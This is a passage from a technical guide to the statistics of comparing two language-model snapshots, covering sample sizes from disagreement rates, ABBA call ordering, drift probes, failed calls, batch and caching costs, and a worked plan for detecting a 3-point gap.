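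Splitting the test into segments reduces precision, because a segment with a fraction *f* of the pairs has a standard error 1/√*f* times that of the whole test. The table gives the figures for 600 pairs at a pass rate of about 70%.

| Share of the pairs | Standard error relative to the whole | Standard error of A − B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 80% | 1.12 | 3.0 points |
| 60% | 1.29 | 3.4 points |
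| 40% | 1.58 | 4.2 points |
| 20% | 2.24 | 5.9 points |

In the previous section's example, A led by 2 points for the first 60% of the test and then trailed by 3. With 600 pairs, the evaluator could not distinguish either difference from zero. With 10,000 pairs, the split would typically give a 2-point lead (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.6), then a 3-point deficit (95% confidence interval 1 to 5).

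If the probes show a change in B but none in A or the grader, A's earlier answers still represent the current A, and the evaluator can use them to recover some of the lost precision. Comparing all 600 of A's answers with B's last 240 gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 4.2. But this comparison is no longer paired, so any shared drift that the probes missed would affect the two averages differently.

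### False alarms and tempting splits

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose the software raises an alarm whenever all five border inputs give three identical answers. With 30 checks on each of three endpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. Repeating a suspicious check immediately, and raising the alarm only if both checks meet the condition, reduces that chance to less than 0.01%. A rule this strict can miss an update that breaks only some of the ties, so an evaluator may prefer a lower threshold followed by a longer second check.

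A false alarm does little harm if the evaluator reports both segments. They estimate the same difference, and averaging them, weighted by size, restores the original result. Reporting only one segment is risky, especially after seeing which model it favours.

Probes can also detect real changes that are too small to matter. A single step of fine-tuning or a new type of processor may break a tie without affecting any benchmark score. But the evaluator usually can't confirm from the scores that a change was too small to matter. If B changes 60% of the way through 600 pairs, the estimated change in its pass rate has a standard error of 3.8 points, so a real change of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Reporting the pooled difference alongside the separate differences before and after the change lets readers see how much the result depends on the split.

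The evaluator should not choose the split by looking at the scores being compared. If nothing changed but the evaluator tried every split between 10% and 90% of the way through a long test, the largest apparent change in A's lead would pass an ordinary 5% significance test nearly half the time. With 600 pairs, that change would typically be more than 10 points. The evaluator can instead fix the alarm rule in advance and choose the split from the probes, the saved metadata or the provider's changelog before calculating A − B.

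An evaluator without probes could look for a jump in the sum of the two models' scores. If both scores are equally noisy, random error in their sum is uncorrelated with random error in their difference, so choosing the split this way adds little bias. But detecting a 5-point change in one model would take about 2,600 pairs on each side of the split.

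## How many calls does a sound comparison need?

For short calls, the number needed depends mainly on how small a gap the evaluator wants to detect and how often the two models disagree. Detecting a 3-point gap typically takes about 1,730 questions, each put to both models. Running the calls in ABBA order barely increases that number. Agent tasks that last for hours are harder to compare because the evaluator can fill only a few slots in the ABBA sequence.

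### Counting disagreements

When A and B answer the same question, the difference between their scores is +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be the share of questions on which exactly one model passes and *g* the true gap between the pass rates. The difference then has a mean of *g* and a variance of *D* − *g*². For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

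*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *g*²) / *g*²

questions. With a gap of 3 points and 20% disagreement, *n* is about 1,730. A alone would pass about 199 of those questions and B alone about 147, so the result rests on a lead of 52 questions.

If the models answer different questions, the variance is the sum of the two models' variances. At a pass rate of 70%, that is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the evaluator needs about 3,660 questions for each model.

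| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement | No pairing, 70% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,830 | 15,670 | 23,510 | 32,930 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,910 | 5,870 | 8,230 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,730 | 2,610 | 3,660 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 | 1,320 |

A disagreement rate of about 20% is a reasonable first guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models with similar scores and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 70%, that is 0.21, half the variance without pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar saving in 40 comparisons of small open models, where pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

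Individual pairs can be far from the typical figure. Among the top ten models on one leaderboard, Kotawala found that 778 questions could separate two neighbours 1.73 points apart, while two others 1.88 points apart needed 5,786. The first pair needed fewer because the two models gave nearly the same answers throughout.

Successive versions of a model may not agree that closely. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%.

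A pilot can replace the guessed value of *D* with an estimate. If the models disagree on 40 of 200 pilot questions, the 95% confidence interval for *D* runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%, so detecting a 3-point gap would take between 1,260 and 2,210 questions. The evaluator can also update *D* during the main test without adding much bias, provided the software shows only how often the models disagree, not which one is ahead.

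Using a power calculator can lead to a test with only about half the questions it needs. Kotawala tried five common tools and formulas on two models with pass rates of 65% and 60%. With three of the five, a user who adjusted the output for pairing in the usual way would get 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can instead simulate a test in which some questions are easy or hard for both models.

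### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking each question several times reduces the part of the variance that comes from a model's changing answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. With *K* answers per question from each model, the variance *D* − *g*² becomes

question variance + answer variance / *K*.

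On a mathematics benchmark, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from variation in a model's answers to the same question. If it is exactly half, a total variance of 0.20 splits into 0.04 from questions and 0.16 from answers. Collecting four answers per question from each model would then reduce the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap from 1,730 to about 700, but increase the number of calls from 3,460 to about 5,600. Adding new questions therefore takes fewer calls than repeating the same ones.

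Repeats can help when the benchmark is too small. With 500 questions and the same split, ten answers per question from each model would be enough, which means 10,000 calls. With fewer than about 350 questions, no number of repeats would be enough. The evaluator should average the repeats for each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent observations.

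Setting the temperature to zero does not always reduce the total variation. Miller gives an example in which it removes all the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variation between questions, leaving the total unchanged.

Related questions also carry less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of *m*, such as several about the same passage, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number rises by a factor of

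1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and 1,730 questions become about 2,430.

The effect can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Coding tasks from the same software project were less alike than problems from the same template, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

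A comparison needs more questions when the gap between the models varies between groups of questions. In one of Kotawala's leaderboard pairs, the leading model's 6.6-point advantage came mainly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. Evaluators need this correction only if they want the result to hold for subjects outside the benchmark.

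The choice of grader adds an error that more questions cannot reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small compared with those that accounted for different graders and differently worded grading prompts. An evaluator can ignore this error when making a claim about one named grader and prompt, but needs several graders to claim that A is better in general.

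### What the order adds

The next table shows how the order and the drift correction change the variance. Every design has the same assumptions: each call uses a different question, pass rates are about 70%, and the true gap is 3 points.

| Design | Factor on the variance | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ABBA blocks | 1 | 7,320 |
| Separate ABA groups | 9/8 | 8,230 |
| Alternating, polynomial drift removed, at least 30 slots | 1.00 to 1.01 | 7,320 to 7,400 |
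| Sequential run, no correction | 1 | 7,320 |
| Sequential run, linear or quadratic drift removed | 4 | 29,300 |
| Sequential run, cubic or quartic drift removed | 7.1 | 52,000 |

The uncorrected sequential run looks cheap only because the table leaves out bias.

Giving both models the same question within each pair of an ABBA block reduces the number of calls from 7,320 to 3,460. Detecting a gap of 2 points instead of 3 multiplies the number by 2.3. The number of calls also depends on the disagreement rate and any grouping of the questions, but the choice between ABBA, pairs ordered by coin toss and simple alternation hardly affects it.

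Kotawala found that a test designed to allow early stopping, and to stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results, needed about 2.15 times as many questions to guarantee the same power. It may still finish sooner if the true gap is large.

### Failed calls

Suppose each call has an independent 5% chance of failing. Both calls in a pair then succeed 90% of the time (0.95²), and all four calls in an ABBA block succeed 81% of the time (0.95⁴). An evaluator who discards incomplete pairs or blocks therefore loses 10% of the pairs or 19% of the blocks. The standard error is then 5% higher for pairs and 11% higher for blocks than it would be with no failures.

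It is better to run the calls in ABBA order but analyse them as pairs. Over hundreds of blocks, the complete AB and BA pairs remain nearly balanced. A regression can also use the single answers left over from broken pairs, but these add only 2% or 3% to the information because each lacks a partner with the same question.

Failures that depend on the question are more serious. Suppose A and B are equally good overall, but A times out on 5% of the questions and, given more time, would have scored 20 points below B on them. Dropping those questions gives A a false lead of about 1 point. The evaluator should retry failed calls a fixed number of times and decide beforehand whether a question that still times out counts as wrong.

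### Batch discounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer batch services at half price. The user uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later, so the provider decides when each request runs.

OpenAI's *Batch API* accepts only one model per file and offers only a 24-hour completion window. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lets users choose a model for each request, so two Claude models can share a batch, but the requests can run in any order. Most of Anthropic's batches finish within an hour. Google's *Batch API* uses one model per job and aims to finish within 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* runs requests in parallel and retries failures automatically.

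None of these services lets an evaluator run individual calls in ABBA order. The nearest substitute is to submit many small batches for A and B at the same times and treat each batch as a slot. But one model's batch might finish in minutes and the other's the next morning, and any change in between could affect the comparison.

The saving from batching depends on the length of the answers. At Claude Opus 5.5's standard price, 2,000 calls cost $48 if each uses 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A batch would save $24, which is little to gain for giving up control of the timing. With 10,000 tokens of output per call, it would save $204, and an evaluator on a small budget might reasonably accept the risk.

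Batches work well for grading saved answers. The grader is a single model and OpenAI allows 50,000 requests per file, so all of A's and B's answers can go into one shuffled batch.

### Prompt caching

If many requests begin with the same long instructions, a provider can store its processing of that text in a cache and charge less for reusing it. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each model, so a call to B does not delete A's cache. With short calls, each model's next request arrives well before its cache expires, so alternating between A and B costs no more than a sequential run.

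Longer gaps between calls matter more because the stored prompt can expire. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI keeps a stored prompt for at least 30 minutes. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it usually costs a tenth of that normal price. If each model's calls were split into 20 slots and the cache expired between them, the shared instructions for 1,740 calls would cost about 12% more than if they were stored only once, but still only 11% of the price without caching.

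Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a standard cache lifetime of five minutes for Claude, counted from the start of the request. If A and B take turns and each call lasts four minutes, A's cache will expire before its next turn. Running the two models at the same time or paying for the one-hour cache avoids this.

Alternating between models can slightly increase the reuse of cached prompts. OpenAI may spread requests over more machines when traffic exceeds 15 requests a minute, which makes reuse less likely. At 20 calls a minute in total, a sequential run exceeds that threshold because it sends all 20 to one model, while an alternating test sends each model only 10.

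### Long agent tasks

An agent can work on a single task for hours, so an evaluator may be able to run only 8 to 20 slots. A shared 10-point jump can bias the comparison by up to 2.5 points with 8 slots and up to 1 point with 20. Gradual drift can also build up over the hours between slots.

Removing drift leaves fewer readings from which to estimate the noise. For a filter of order *p* and *N* slots, Swanson and Schlamminger estimate the noise with *N* − *p* − 1 degrees of freedom, and the confidence interval must be wider when that number is small. The figures below combine this effect with the increase in the standard error. They show how much wider the 95% interval typically is than in a long test with the same standard error before any correction.

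| Drift removed | 8 slots | 20 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 25% wider | 7% wider |
| Up to quadratic | 45% wider | 9% wider |
| Up to quartic | 141% wider | 11% wider |

With eight slots, removing drift up to the sixth power would raise the standard error by 29% and leave no degrees of freedom, so the evaluator could not calculate a confidence interval from the slot averages. If each slot contains many tasks, the evaluator could instead estimate the noise from the scatter between tasks, but that estimate would leave out anything that affects a whole slot, such as a slow server.

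The coin-toss significance test needs at least six pairs, or 12 slots, to reach the 5% level. With eight slots, *p* is 2/16, or 0.125, even if A wins every pair.

Where possible, the evaluator should start both agents on the same task at the same time, in separate workspaces, so that no fitting is needed. If the agents have to take turns, the eight-slot order ABBABAAB is a good choice because it removes quadratic drift without increasing the standard error.

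The small number of tasks is usually a bigger problem than the order of the calls. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that one, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle authorisation, compares results on 45 paired scenarios. If two agents get different results on nine of them, one must do better on at least eight for the exact test to reach significance. The true gap would have to be about 16 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. A benchmark of this size can't reliably detect a 3-point gap, whatever the order of the calls.

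### A plan for a 3-point comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether snapshots A and B differ by at least 3 points on short, unrelated questions marked by a hosted grader. With the 20% disagreement seen in the pilot, the formula gives 1,730 pairs. Allowing for 10% of pairs to be incomplete raises this to about 1,920. The evaluator rounds up to 2,000, which leaves some room for discarding pairs around an alarm.

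| Purpose | Calls |
|---|---|
| 2,000 questions to A and B | 4,000 |
| Grading the saved answers | 4,000 |
| Searching for border inputs: 1,000 prompts, three times each, on three endpoints | 9,000 (one token each) |
| Reference samples: five border inputs, 50 times each, on three endpoints | 750 (one token each) |
| Twenty checks of A and B during the test | 600 (one token each) |
| Checks of the grader before, during and after grading | 45 (one token each) |

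The probes account for more than half of the calls, but they are so short that they cost little.

The software shuffles the questions and, for every two of them, chooses ABBA or BAAB at random with equal probability. Each call is a fresh request. Four worker processes run at once, each handling complete pairs. If a call takes ten seconds, the test lasts about 2.8 hours. With four pairs in progress, a shared 10-point jump could bias the result by at most 0.02 points. The software checks A and B after every 100 pairs. After collecting all the answers, it sends them to the grader in one shuffled batch.

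Before the first call, the evaluator writes down the following rules:

- The main result is the average difference over complete pairs, with a 95% confidence interval based on the scatter of those differences.
- The software repeats a failed call twice. A pair that is still incomplete is left out, except that a task that exceeds the time limit counts as wrong.
- A second analysis adds linear and quadratic time terms. It is a check and does not replace the main result.
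- If two consecutive checks show a change in A or B, the evaluator leaves out the pairs since the last normal check and reports the difference before and after the change as well as the pooled figure.
- If the grader changes during grading, the evaluator grades all the answers again.
- There is no early stopping. After 500 pairs, the software reports the disagreement rate alone, and the evaluator may add questions if it is well above 20%.

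With 1,800 complete pairs, the standard error is about 1.05 points, so the confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the estimate. If the disagreement rate turned out to be 30% and the evaluator added no questions, the chance of detecting a 3-point gap would fall to about 64%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 2,610 complete pairs.
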